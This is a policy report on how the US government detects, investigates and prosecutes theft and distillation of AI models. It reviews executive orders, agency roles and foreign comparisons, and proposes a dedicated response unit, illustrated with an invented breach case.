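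The certainty officials need depends on what they intend to do. They can warn other developers on reasonable suspicion, because a mistaken warning does little harm. To win a lawsuit, an owner must show that its account is more likely true than not. A prosecutor must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, including what the defendant knew and intended.

#### Why classified evidence is hard to use in court

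The best evidence about a foreign state's role will often be secret. An intercepted message might show that a ministry ordered a theft, but publishing it would reveal that the United States can read the ministry's messages, and the ministry would then change how it communicates. If the evidence came from a human source, publishing it could lead to that person being arrested or killed.

A criminal defendant has the right to see and challenge the evidence against them. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can allow prosecutors to replace a classified document with a summary, as long as the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. If no summary meets that standard and the government still refuses to disclose the document, the judge can exclude evidence or dismiss charges. Prosecutors may decide not to bring the case rather than take that risk.

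The government can use secret evidence more easily for sanctions than in a trial, because officials decide without a jury, and a judge who reviews their decision can usually read the classified material in private. The accused company then has little chance to correct a mistake, and the public cannot check the evidence.

When the first tip about a theft comes from an intelligence agency, prosecutors often look for evidence of the same facts that they can show in court, such as network records and account contents like those in the Ding case. The developer's own logs may be the only evidence of the copying that a jury can see.

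## What has the US government set up so far?

The US government has no publicly known team that works only on the theft of AI intellectual property. President Biden's 2023 order required staff for this work, but six months later the White House reported dedicating staff to a different problem, piracy committed with the help of AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration has since addressed the theft of American AI in several documents, which spread the work across many agencies.

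### What the 2023 order required

Section 5.2(d) of Biden's order gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days, until 27 April 2024, to develop a "training, analysis, and evaluation program" on AI-related risks to intellectual property. The Secretary had to act through the director of the IPR Center and consult the Attorney General. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The programme had five duties:

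1. Dedicate staff to collecting and analysing reports of AI-related IP theft, investigating incidents with implications for national security, and pursuing enforcement where appropriate.
2. Adopt a policy of sharing information with the FBI, Customs and Border Protection, other agencies, state and local authorities, and international organisations.
3. Develop guidance to help companies reduce the risk of theft.
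4. Share information and good practice with AI developers and law enforcement, and evaluate AI systems for violations of IP law.
5. Help the Intellectual Property Enforcement Coordinator, a White House official, to cover AI in the government's strategic plan on IP enforcement.

The first duty covered every stage of a case, from the victim's report to the prosecution. But section 5.2(d) did not specify how many staff to assign or provide any money. It also did not require officials to publish their results, although nearby paragraphs of the order required public reports on AI in electricity planning and in scientific research.

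The wording left open whether "AI-related IP theft" meant stealing AI or stealing with AI. An official could satisfy it by working on either.

The order also split responsibility for information about model security and theft between two departments. Developers reported who held their weights and how they protected them to the Commerce Department. Reports of stolen weights would go to the IPR Center, which is part of Homeland Security. The order named the FBI and the customs service in its information-sharing requirement but covered Commerce only implicitly, under "other agencies". An analyst at the Center might therefore have received a report about a stolen model without knowing what its developer had told Commerce about the model's security. Customs officers are essential in cases about counterfeit goods but can do little about files that leave over a network.

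### What officials reported in April 2024

The White House announced its results on 29 April 2024, two days after the deadline. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) recorded them in a public tracker that followed the order line by line. The White House said it had established a training programme, shared more information about AI theft with state, local and foreign law enforcement, and dedicated staff "to collect, analyze, and investigate AI-enabled digital piracy". On the theft of AI intellectual property and trade secrets, it said only that officials had "continued to investigate".

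Biden introduced the programme as help for AI developers, but the White House assigned its only announced staff to protect film studios and musicians from digital pirates, who might, for example, use AI to dub stolen films into a dozen languages. AI developers had to rely on existing investigators. Those investigators were already active, and prosecutors had charged Linwei Ding with stealing Google's trade secrets the month before.

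The White House's claims in the tracker leave out two tasks: evaluating AI systems for IP violations and helping to update the strategic plan.

According to the Department of Homeland Security, the training programme would help industry and domestic law enforcement "better understand and respond to AI-related IP theft". The IPR Center's course with Michigan State University was for brand-protection professionals, who look for fakes of their employers' products. An engineer who guards model weights would probably learn little from it.

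#### Was the order carried out?

Stanford's researchers marked section 5.2(d) as "Implemented", a label they used when they found enough public evidence of full implementation besides the White House's own fact sheet. The evidence here came from the website of Homeland Security, the department whose work they were checking. The site described the training and invited people to report IP violations involving AI.

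They were stricter about Commerce's collection of information from AI developers, which they rated as only "in progress", partly because the department had not revealed which companies had to comply. They could have asked similar questions about the IPR Center, such as how many people it had assigned and whether any of them worked on stolen AI. The verdict is generous for the staff, though it is fair for the training programme.

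The tracker gives no headcount, budget or number of cases for the programme. The IPR Center does publish overall figures for the 2023 fiscal year:

| Measure | IP theft and commercial fraud, fiscal year 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cases opened | 623 |
| Criminal arrests | 434 |
| Indictments | 327 |
| Convictions | 206 |
| Seizures | 2,444 |
| Retail value of seized goods | $1.11 billion |

These figures don't cover the programme's work, because that fiscal year ended a month before Biden signed the order. They also have no separate category for AI. The last measure suits the Center's usual cases, such as fake watches, which officials can value at the price of real ones. It can't be applied in the same way to an unreleased model, which has no retail price.

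### What happened after the revocation

According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

The revocation ended the instruction to dedicate staff to AI theft, but it did not close the IPR Center, which predated the order by two decades. The center's agents did not need the order to investigate trade-secret theft, which was already a crime.

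The training seems to have survived the review, since the Center's website was still inviting people to register after the revocation. Alhabash, Kammel and colleagues published the research meant to inform the course, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Protection*, in August 2025, sixteen months after the White House announced it. They surveyed and interviewed professionals in IP and brand protection. Of those surveyed, 38% said their organisation was "not equipped" to deal with AI threats to IP, and only 18% said it had a protocol for AI. One interviewee said that counterfeiters could now produce packaging that might look better than the original.

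This research is useful for companies that sell consumer goods but has little use for AI developers trying to protect a model, although Alhabash and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work that watermarks might help against illegal copying of models. It is unclear whether the staff assigned in 2024 still work on AI-enabled piracy.

The Center has people who could investigate the theft of a model. The FBI's intellectual property unit works there, according to the IPR Center, and covers trade secret theft as well as counterfeits and copyright infringement. But the FBI's counterintelligence division handles theft on behalf of a foreign government. Investigators often cannot tell at the start which kind of case they have; Ding's case, for example, began with theft charges alone.

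### A larger role for defence and intelligence agencies

In a national security memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25, Biden had also told officials to review intelligence priorities within 90 days so that the intelligence agencies would get better at identifying foreign threats to American AI. The deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump took office.

Trump left NSM-25 in force when he revoked the executive order, then replaced it in June 2026 with his own memorandum, NSPM-11. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House complained that NSM-25 had imposed "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single suppliers. Neither complaint concerned protecting AI from theft, which both administrations have supported.

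#### The 2025 action plan

Trump's first substantial policy on the subject was in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. It recommended that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI (the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models) and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect AI from risks such as hackers and insiders. The government would "enable the private sector to actively protect" its own inventions, so companies would do most of the protecting.

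The plan also recommended collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. This could expose a theft that the victim had missed. But the plan did not present it as a way to find stolen models, and an analyst who was only measuring foreign progress might not ask where a model had come from.

The plan also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by Homeland Security. Banks, electricity companies and other industries already have such centres, through which members warn each other about attacks. The AI-ISAC would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals.

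A centre for infrastructure operators would mainly help organisations that use AI. For example, a power company might learn that attackers had found a way to manipulate a model it relied on. AI developers could presumably also take part and share signs of an intrusion, but the plan put the proposal under infrastructure security and covered the protection of AI inventions elsewhere. The proposal was also not binding. When Trump issued an executive order on AI security eleven months later, he did not mention the AI-ISAC.

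#### The NSA's AI Security Center

NSPM-11 assigned more specific responsibilities. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* describes the memorandum's aims as faster military adoption of AI and the protection of frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directed officials, including the director of the NSA acting through the agency's AI Security Center, to work with AI companies. These officials could share information with the companies and offer them joint testing, joint research and technical support.

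This center is probably the closest the government has to a dedicated unit. It has a permanent home and a remit limited to AI, and the NSA's intelligence work gives it information about foreign hackers that companies lack. But it works on AI security in general. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) introduced advice that the center had written with American and allied agencies for organisations running AI systems that someone else developed. Most of those organisations are customers of AI developers and mainly want their systems to work reliably and keep data confidential.

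The center also cannot take a case to court, because the NSA is an intelligence agency with no power to arrest or charge anyone. If the center discovers who stole a model, another agency has to build the case.

Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, according to the White House. They include the Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the director of the FBI, but not the Secretary of Commerce. Commerce runs CAISI and the Entity List, so its staff would normally help to assess a suspect model and restrict the company behind it. The omission does not stop them, but it suggests that Trump's advisers saw protecting models mainly as a task for defence and intelligence.

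### The memorandum on distillation

The administration addressed foreign distillation campaigns separately, in a memorandum that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent to the heads of federal departments and agencies on 23 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) gives the memorandum's official number as NSTM-4.

Kratsios accepted that legitimate distillation is a valid part of AI development and objected to systematic campaigns that use proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* lists four things the administration planned to do:

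- share intelligence about the campaigns with American companies
- improve cooperation across the private sector
- develop countermeasures with companies
- explore action against those responsible

Axios reports that the intelligence would include the tactics the distillers used. That could help a developer recognise a method it had not yet seen on its own service. But the information would flow from the government to the companies, and none of the four steps requires a developer to report a campaign. The government would still depend on voluntary reports for much of what it knew.

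The memorandum was a policy statement, not a binding regulation, and according to The Next Web it included no sanctions or additions to the Entity List. Its wording, "explore", was also a weak commitment. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced its bill on AI model theft, which according to Just Security would make some steps compulsory. Kratsios left such decisions to the administration, which was preparing for Trump's visit to Beijing the following month.

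The most visible result so far is the advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September, in which they named six Chinese companies. Kratsios had promised this kind of information-sharing, although much of the information was already public and some of the details were wrong.

The public advisory also came late, nearly seven months after OpenAI complained to a House committee about DeepSeek on 12 February. By Anthropic's account, Alibaba's campaign, the largest known, ran from May to July, so a developer that waited for the advisory would have learned of the campaign only after it had ended. Agencies may have warned companies privately before the advisory, as the memorandum allowed.

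Neither Homeland Security Investigations nor its IPR Center was among the agencies that issued the advisory, although Biden had chosen the Center to analyse AI-related theft. The cyber and intelligence agencies worked with the FBI on the advisory, the government's most detailed accusation about the copying of American models. That seems a reasonable choice, since the evidence consisted of accounts and network traffic rather than goods.

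### What Executive Order 14409 covers

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes it US policy to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". This phrase is in the opening statement of purpose, and none of the tasks that follow concerns reports of theft.

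Within 30 days, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that chose to take part. Its job is to find software flaws, confirm them, and coordinate repairs. For example, if an AI model discovered a flaw in a program that banks use, the clearinghouse could help get a fix to the banks before criminals exploited it. This work might prevent a theft of model weights by fixing a flaw in a developer's systems, but it doesn't include helping a developer whose weights have already been stolen.

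The Congressional Research Service describes the clearinghouse more broadly, as a place to centralise information about AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. Officials could perhaps expand it to cover attempts to steal models. They would first need money, because the order relied on existing budgets and the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funding for the 2027 fiscal year.

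#### The priority for prosecutors

The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or uses AI during a break-in to commit another crime. This priority depends on the offender's method rather than on what they take.

| Case | Does the priority apply? |
|---|---|
| A gang uses AI agents to break into a developer's network and copy its weights | Yes |
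| The same gang uses AI agents to break into a hospital and copy patient records | Yes |
| A gang breaks in without using AI and copies the weights | No |
| An engineer with permission to open the weights copies them for a rival | No |
| A company distils a model through false accounts | Doubtful: a prosecutor would first have to show that its access was illegal |

The order covers the two criminal trade-secret laws only through a general reference to "all other applicable Federal criminal laws". Prosecutors can still bring cases under these laws, as they did against Ding before the order, but the order gives them no particular reason to hurry with a case like his.

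#### Early access to unreleased models

Another part of the order could help officials judge how serious a theft is. The director of the NSA decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. If someone stole one of these models before its release, the NSA might already know what the thief could do with it.

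The arrangement is voluntary, so the government may know nothing about a model whose developer declines. The Congressional Research Service warns of a new risk as well, that attackers may target federal systems that hold sensitive details about many companies' models. The order partly addresses this by requiring protections against hackers, insiders and improper use of the developers' intellectual property.

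The order requires the government to expand its recruitment of cybersecurity specialists, but it requires no other hiring. Some of those recruits could work on stolen models, though the order does not reserve any for that work.

### Who does what now

If a developer discovered that someone had copied an unreleased model, it would probably call the FBI, which can open an investigation and apply for a search warrant. CISA could warn other companies about the intruder's methods, and the NSA could search its intelligence for signs of a foreign buyer. If a suspiciously similar model appeared months later, CAISI could test it. CAISI has evaluated Chinese models, but its published assessments measure the models' capabilities rather than trace their origins.

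Justice Department prosecutors would decide whether to bring charges. If the thief were abroad, the Commerce Department could restrict the thief's access to American technology. The State Department could propose sanctions.

Each agency would be doing something it already knows how to do, but nobody is specifically responsible for making sure that all of it happens. The FBI agent who takes the call may not know that CAISI could help, and CAISI may not hear about the theft at all. If the developer filled in the IPR Center's online form instead, the report would go first to an office that mostly deals with counterfeits and piracy, although the FBI agents who work there could pass it on.

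The agencies' standard questions are also better suited to other crimes. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI and other agencies, asks victims for the time and place of the incident, the type of activity, the number of people affected and the equipment used. A developer reporting a distillation campaign would have to volunteer the account names, payment details and prompts that an analyst could compare with other reports.

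The closest US law enforcement has come to a specialised team is the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort of the Justice and Commerce Departments that coordinated the case against Ding. It dealt with illegal transfers of many kinds of sensitive technology, so it was not dedicated to AI either.

The FBI or an intelligence agency may have a team for AI theft that it has not announced. Secrecy might suit an intelligence unit, but a unit that depends on reports from companies needs them to know it exists. In October 2026, after all the orders and memoranda described here, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which might take on some of this work. For now, the main agencies divide the work roughly as follows.

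| Agency | Receives reports of theft? | Analyses them? | Investigates? | Can penalise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Yes, through field offices and its online complaint centre | Yes, for its own cases and joint advisories | Yes: trade-secret theft, economic espionage and hacking | No: it passes cases to prosecutors |
| NSA | Mainly from its government and defence clients and partner companies | Yes, using foreign intelligence and its AI Security Center | Not as a criminal matter | No |
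| CISA | Yes, voluntary reports of cyber incidents for now | Yes, mainly to warn other possible victims | No | No penalties for the thief |
| Homeland Security Investigations, including the IPR Center | Yes, through the Center's website | Yes, mostly counterfeits, piracy and trade fraud | Yes, including trade-secret theft | It can seize goods and websites, but prosecutors bring charges |
| Justice Department | Usually through investigators | Yes, to decide whether the evidence supports a charge | It directs cases together with the FBI and other investigators | Yes: it can prosecute, and courts set the sentence |
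| Commerce Department | Mainly tips about breaches of export rules | Yes, when it considers a company for the Entity List | Yes, for breaches of export rules | Yes: export restrictions and fines |
| CAISI (part of Commerce) | Not its usual role: developers give it models to test | It can assess a suspect model's abilities | No | No |

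## What would a dedicated unit do, and whom would it need?

A dedicated unit would take each report of AI theft through eight steps, from the developer's first phone call to a final answer. About 20 people could probably do the work, and machine-learning engineers would be the hardest to hire.

### From the first call to the final answer

| Step | What comes in | What the unit decides | What goes out |
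|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A call or form from a developer, cloud company or employee | Does this concern stolen AI assets or unauthorised distillation, or does it belong to another office? | A case number, a named contact and a list of missing facts |
| Triage | The first facts and the model's known abilities | How quickly must someone act? | A deadline and a lead analyst |
| Preservation of evidence | A list of the machines, accounts and outside companies that may hold traces | Which records will disappear first? | Requests to keep records, and copies of logs |
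| Technical analysis | Logs, file lists and sometimes a suspect model | What left, and could the thief use it? | An estimate of the loss, with a level of confidence |
| Comparison across victims | Network addresses, tools, names and payment details from all cases | Do two reports describe one campaign? | A merged case, or a note that nothing matched |
| Warning | Signs that other developers could search for | Who needs to know, and could a warning alert the suspect? | A warning without the victim's name or secrets |
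| Referral | The case file | Which agencies have the power to act? | A file for investigators, prosecutors or sanctions officials |
| Feedback | Results from the other steps | How much may the reporter learn? | An answer, even if the unit found nothing |

The steps overlap. Someone has to start saving evidence during the first call, and the technical analysis may show that a case is more urgent than it seemed.

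The unit should prioritise cases by what someone can still prevent. It should act within an hour if the copying is still going on, if a cloud company could freeze the server that holds the copy, or if the suspect is about to leave the country. It should act within a day if the copying has finished but the model is unreleased or unusually good at something dangerous, because the same thief may be inside another developer's network. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, the case can usually wait a week.

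Some evidence disappears quickly. A computer loses the contents of its working memory when it shuts down, and a thief can delete a rented server in minutes. Federal law lets officials require a cloud or communications company to preserve its existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while investigators apply for a warrant. The preservation request doesn't need a judge's approval, so the unit could send it within the first hour.

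A fraud case in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) illustrates the comparison step. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri reported sending more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent bank account, and the recovery team at the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) got the account frozen. A month later a city government in Oregon reported a loss of over $6 million. The team searched its records and found that the money had gone to the same account. It alerted the banks, and the Oregon bank recalled the payment. Model thieves may leave no link as easy to spot as a shared account number. The unit would have to record network addresses, tools and payment details in the same format for every case, or it would miss matches between cases.

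Companies will sometimes act on a warning without a legal order. The IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026) describes a "Disruption Week" in which companies voluntarily interrupted millions of accounts used by fraud gangs in Southeast Asia, while the government shared information. But investigators often want to delay a warning so that the suspect doesn't hear of it and destroy evidence. A sensible rule would delay only the details that could identify the suspect, only when agents have planned a search, and never for more than a day.

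Referral can also cause delays. According to an FBI web page archived in 2021, counterintelligence agents pass a trade-secret case to a criminal squad if they find no foreign sponsor, and criminal investigators pass it back if they begin to suspect one. Each new team has to learn what the thief took and why it matters. A unit with both kinds of investigator could keep the case.

The unit could easily neglect to give feedback, but a company that never hears what happened to its report has little reason to file another. Even when the details are classified, the unit could usually tell the company whether its report matched another case.

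### What the report form should ask

The FBI's general questions about a cyber incident would miss most of what an analyst needs to know about stolen weights. IC3 accepts complaints about stolen intellectual property, computer intrusion and economic espionage, but its analysts assign each complaint only one crime type. Trade secret theft is in the same category as pirated films and counterfeit goods, and that category received 2,386 complaints in 2025. A complaint about an intruder who copied weights might be filed under "data breach" instead. The "AI related" label would not help much, since it covers any complaint that mentions AI, and 22,364 did in 2025.

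A form for weight theft should have these additional fields:

| Field | What the unit can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model, version and release date | Judge how far the model is ahead of free ones |
| Share of the weights that someone read, and share known to have left | Estimate whether the thief has a working model |
| File sizes and number format | Convert network traffic into a share of the model |
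| Encryption state, and which accounts could use the keys | Tell a usable copy from a useless one |
| Other files taken, such as the code that runs or trains the model | Judge whether the thief could also develop the model further |
| Safeguards lost | Find out whether the copy still refuses dangerous requests |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Set the priority and decide which officials to tell |
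| File hashes and planted fingerprints | Recognise a copy that turns up later |
| Date on which the logs expire | Save the oldest records first |
| What the suspect knows about the discovery | Decide whether agents can still search by surprise |

The encryption field needs particular care because a developer could truthfully report that its weights were encrypted even though the thief had received a readable copy. An encrypted file is useless to a thief without the key, but many storage systems automatically decrypt files for any account with permission to read them.

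The safeguards field matters because developers often keep several versions of a model, and an early research version may never have learned to refuse requests. Stealing such a version would save a thief from having to train away the refusals in the released one.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Identical files have the same hash, so a cloud company could look for the stolen files without receiving a copy of them. But a thief who changes even one number in a file changes its hash.

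A developer should be able to get help before completing all this. The first call need only cover which model is involved, whether data is still leaving and whom to phone. The rest can follow within a day.

### The first 72 hours of an invented case

The company, the contractor and all the figures in this example are invented.

Larkfield, an American developer, plans to release a new model in six weeks. The weights take up 1.05 terabytes, in 100 files of 10.5 gigabytes each. At 8 a.m. on a Monday, an engineer notices that the account of a contractor who maintains storage systems read 84 of the files on Sunday. The account copied them to another machine inside the company. That machine has been sending data to a rented server for ten hours at 100 megabits a second.

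That speed amounts to 45 gigabytes an hour, so about 450 gigabytes, or 43% of the model, have already left. Transferring all 84 files would take almost 20 hours. The engineer cuts the connection, disables the account and leaves the machine switched on to preserve its memory.

| Hours after discovery | What happens | What this may stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Larkfield cuts the connection | The second half of the transfer |
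| 1 | Larkfield phones the unit, which treats the case as top priority | Delay while the company looks for the right office |
| 2 | The unit orders the cloud company to preserve its records and asks it to suspend the rented server | The loss of evidence |
| 5 | The cloud company suspends the server | Further copying from the server |
| 6 | The unit sends the server's address to other developers without mentioning a contractor | Transfers to the same server from other companies |
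| 24 | Agents with warrants search the contractor's home and copy the server | The destruction of evidence at his home |
| 40 | A second developer finds the server's address in its logs | A theft there that is at an earlier stage |
| 72 | The unit sends Larkfield a written assessment | Decisions based on guesses |

The cloud company's records show that 180 gigabytes, or 17% of the model, went from the server to a commercial proxy before the suspension. Nobody can get that data back. It would not run on its own, though it might reveal parts of the architecture.

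Nobody has been hurt, so California requires no report from Larkfield unless the company's own safety framework promises one. Larkfield may have to tell the EU's AI Office within five days, if it signed the European code of practice, and CISA within 72 hours, if CISA's rule is in force and covers the company. It should also tell the NSA if the agency had early access to the model, since the NSA may already know how good the model is at hacking. Larkfield also needs to tell the contractor's employer, but only after the search, because a colleague might warn him.

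After 72 hours the analyst still cannot say who did it. The contractor says someone else used his password, and examining his laptop will take weeks. The unit cannot identify the proxy's customer without help from a company abroad.

The 16 files that the account did not read are a worse problem. The thief may have run out of time, or a second account may already have copied them. Larkfield keeps detailed logs for only 90 days, so an analyst who finds no sign of copying cannot rule out an earlier theft. The engineers also cannot run a provenance test, because no suspect model has appeared.

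A careful analyst would therefore judge with moderate confidence that a complete copy probably did not leave during this incident, and would report that the thief and any sponsor are unknown. Larkfield could use this assessment to decide whether to release the model early, change its defences or both.

### Whom would the unit hire?

A team of 20 might look like this. The numbers are an estimate, since no such team exists to copy.

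| Skill | People | Work in the Larkfield case |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | 5 | Work out whether the missing files prevent the model from running, and run provenance tests if a suspect model appears |
| Forensic investigators | 5 | Copy memory and logs, examine the laptop and keep the evidence fit for court |
| Counterintelligence analysts | 4 | Look for a foreign sponsor and for similar approaches to other contractors |
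| Trade-secret prosecutors | 2 | Obtain the warrants and check that the files qualify as secrets |
| Linguists and China specialists | 2 | Read messages, company records and job offers in Chinese |
| Coordinators | 2 | Take calls, track deadlines and write the warnings |

The specialists would need to work on the same cases from the start. A linguist who does not know what a training cluster is might miss the important line in a job offer, and an engineer might handle a laptop in a way that makes its contents useless in court. The linguists who specialise in China would be the busiest at first, but the unit should also have access to speakers of other languages, since a thief may also be Russian, Iranian or American.

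Twenty people could not easily keep several desks staffed around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours, and an employee works about 1,750 of them after holidays and training, so one desk takes five people. It would be cheaper to have an existing 24-hour operations centre answer the phone and keep one engineer and one investigator on call.

#### Pay and hiring

Federal pay is well below what frontier developers offer. The Tech Force is a federal programme that recruits technologists for up to two years. Engineers hired through it start at $125,776 in the Defense Department, according to Military Times' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (2026). *Trump administration launches US Tech Force to hire 1000 technologists* (2025) gave a pay range of $150,000 to $200,000 for the programme as a whole. Frontier developers have advertised base salaries above $300,000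 for experienced machine-learning engineers, and most add shares that may be worth more than the salary.

Twenty people at these federal salaries would cost between $2.5 million and $4 million a year, before benefits, equipment and offices. The total is small for a government programme, so the difficulty is the limit on individual salaries.

In Executive Order 14409, President Trump told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to expand the Tech Force's hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists by 1 August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. OPM had begun recruiting such specialists in April. Nextgov's *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force* (2026) reports that the administration had earlier pushed out over 19,500 technology, data and cyber workers.

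Getting candidates into government technology jobs takes longer than finding them. On 2 June, OPM's director told agencies that 1,829 vetted candidates for these jobs were available (Kupor, 2026, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*). That month, the Tech Force had only about 60 engineers at work. By mid-November it had about 500, half its goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

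Tech Force candidates would suit some of the unit's posts. The first two lists that OPM sent to agencies covered 353 software engineers and 201 data scientists, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*, and these people could build the case database and the tools that search logs. But the programme targets people early in their careers, and few of them will have trained a large model or testified in court. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports on plans to let individual departments recruit, which could let the unit's host advertise for the skills it lacks.

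Location may also make recruiting harder. OPM's vacancy notice for a *Mission Engineer* at the Defense Department requires work in Washington and rules out remote work, but most frontier developers are in the San Francisco area. An office in the San Francisco area would help the unit recruit and reach victims quickly.

#### Security clearances

LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis of the programme, puts the usual wait for a security clearance at two to six months or more. An engineer who waits six months loses a quarter of a two-year term. Agencies can grant an interim clearance to people whose first checks raise no concerns, but LawAI finds that they do so unevenly.

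The unit can reduce the problem by keeping most of its work unclassified. A developer's logs are commercially sensitive but not state secrets, so an engineer without a clearance could examine them. Only the staff who search foreign intelligence for a buyer or sponsor would need clearance from the first day.

In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien recommend an emergency reserve of AI security experts who already have security clearances. This would suit a unit that may handle one serious theft of model weights in a year and three the next. The reservists would have to practise together so that they don't spend the first day of a crisis learning the procedures.

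#### Conflicts of interest

The people best able to judge a theft from a frontier developer often work for its rivals. The Tech Force borrows managers from companies, and MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners* lists OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but not Anthropic, among the force's 37 partners in June.

Suppose a manager on leave from OpenAI joined the unit. If Anthropic reported a theft, the manager would learn which of Anthropic's defences had failed and what its next model could do, and would later return to OpenAI. Anthropic might well therefore decide not to report the theft.

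The usual rules address part of this. Borrowed managers take unpaid leave, and federal employees may not act in matters that affect their own finances. But LawAI notes that technology workers often receive shares over several years, and ethics officials have to review each case. It is also a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, but they would still remember any training methods they had learned.

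Secondees could build tools and train colleagues without seeing case files, while permanent staff hired from universities, national laboratories and smaller companies handle the reports. This would work better than barring each secondee from cases that involve their employer or its competitors, because there are so few frontier developers that the bar would exclude secondees from most of the important cases.

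### What have comparable units achieved?

IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, almost 3,000 a day. Analysts used them to identify dozens of companies that had unknowingly hired North Korean IT workers, some of whom also stole company data. A single employer might have seen only one bad hire, and an AI theft unit would similarly have to connect reports from separate companies.

The Disruptive Technology Strike Force had a narrower task and a different structure. When it launched in February 2023, it combined the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and 14 federal prosecutors' offices in 12 metropolitan regions, according to the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. The Justice Department's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024) lists 14 cases, one guilty plea and orders cutting off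 29 organisations from controlled American goods. Most of the cases concerned smuggled goods, and only three involved employees accused of taking secrets to China.

One of those three was Weibao Wang, a former Apple engineer accused of taking source code for self-driving cars. Agents had searched his home in 2018, and he left for China soon afterwards. Prosecutors announced the charges in May 2023 as a result of the new Strike Force's work. The case shows that the Strike Force could bring charges, but not that it detected thefts any faster.

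#### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea has the most developed system, which divides the work among three bodies. Its police uncovered 179 technology leaks in 2025 and took action against 378 people, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China linked to over half of Korea's outbound technology leaks last year* (2026). Current or former employees were responsible for 148 of the leaks. Only 33 involved attempts to send technology abroad.

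The country's intelligence service concentrates on those foreign cases. It detected 107 between 2021 and 2025, or about 21 a year, according to The Korea Times' *Nearly 4 in 10 Korean industrial technology leaks involve semiconductors* (2026). That count covers every industry in a country with world-leading makers of chips, screens and ships. A unit dealing only with AI models would probably see fewer serious cases, not counting distillation.

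The third body, the intellectual property ministry's "technology police", is the closest to the team that Biden's order seemed to describe. It had 22 staff in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily, and grew from 27 to 61 officers in a reorganisation that took effect on 30 June 2026, according to Herald Business. The same investigators had handled trade secrets, patents and designs, but the ministry gave trade secrets their own division because these cases are harder to prove and more often involve critical technology.

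Lee (2026) reports in *반도체·AI 등 첨단기술 유출 ‘원천봉쇄’* that the new division has 21 investigators, including former patent examiners, scientists with doctorates and lawyers. Other teams look for technologies at high risk of theft and set standards for investigations. The ministry also offers rewards to informants, and outside experts can review the most intrusive searches. An American unit could copy both measures. Rewards would be particularly useful, since employees may know of a theft that their company has missed or prefers to hide.

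It is too early to judge the expansion's results. Financial News' *Amid Stronger Crackdowns on Technology Leaks and Counterfeits* (2026) reports a 32% rise in suspects in the first half of 2026, but that period ended as the new officers started work. The figure also includes sellers of counterfeit goods.

Taiwan involves prosecutors from the start. Its High Prosecutors Office has an intellectual property branch that handles thefts of critical technology. In July 2025 the chipmaker TSMC reported a suspected theft of its most advanced manufacturing process, and the branch charged three current and former engineers before the end of August. American prosecutors were similarly quick to charge Linwei Ding, two months after the FBI searched his home, but Google had taken 19 months to discover the theft, and prosecutors can do little for a developer that hasn't noticed one.

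### Which agency should host it?

| Host | What the unit gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement, such as the FBI | Warrants, local offices and experience with evidence for court | Some companies' trust, because they fear a public trial; some speed in warning others |
| An intelligence agency, such as the NSA | Foreign intelligence that could reveal a theft the victim missed | The power to arrest; evidence that it can easily show to a court or a company |
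| A civilian technical body, such as CAISI | Engineers who test models, and working relationships with developers | Warrants, investigators and experience with uncooperative suspects |

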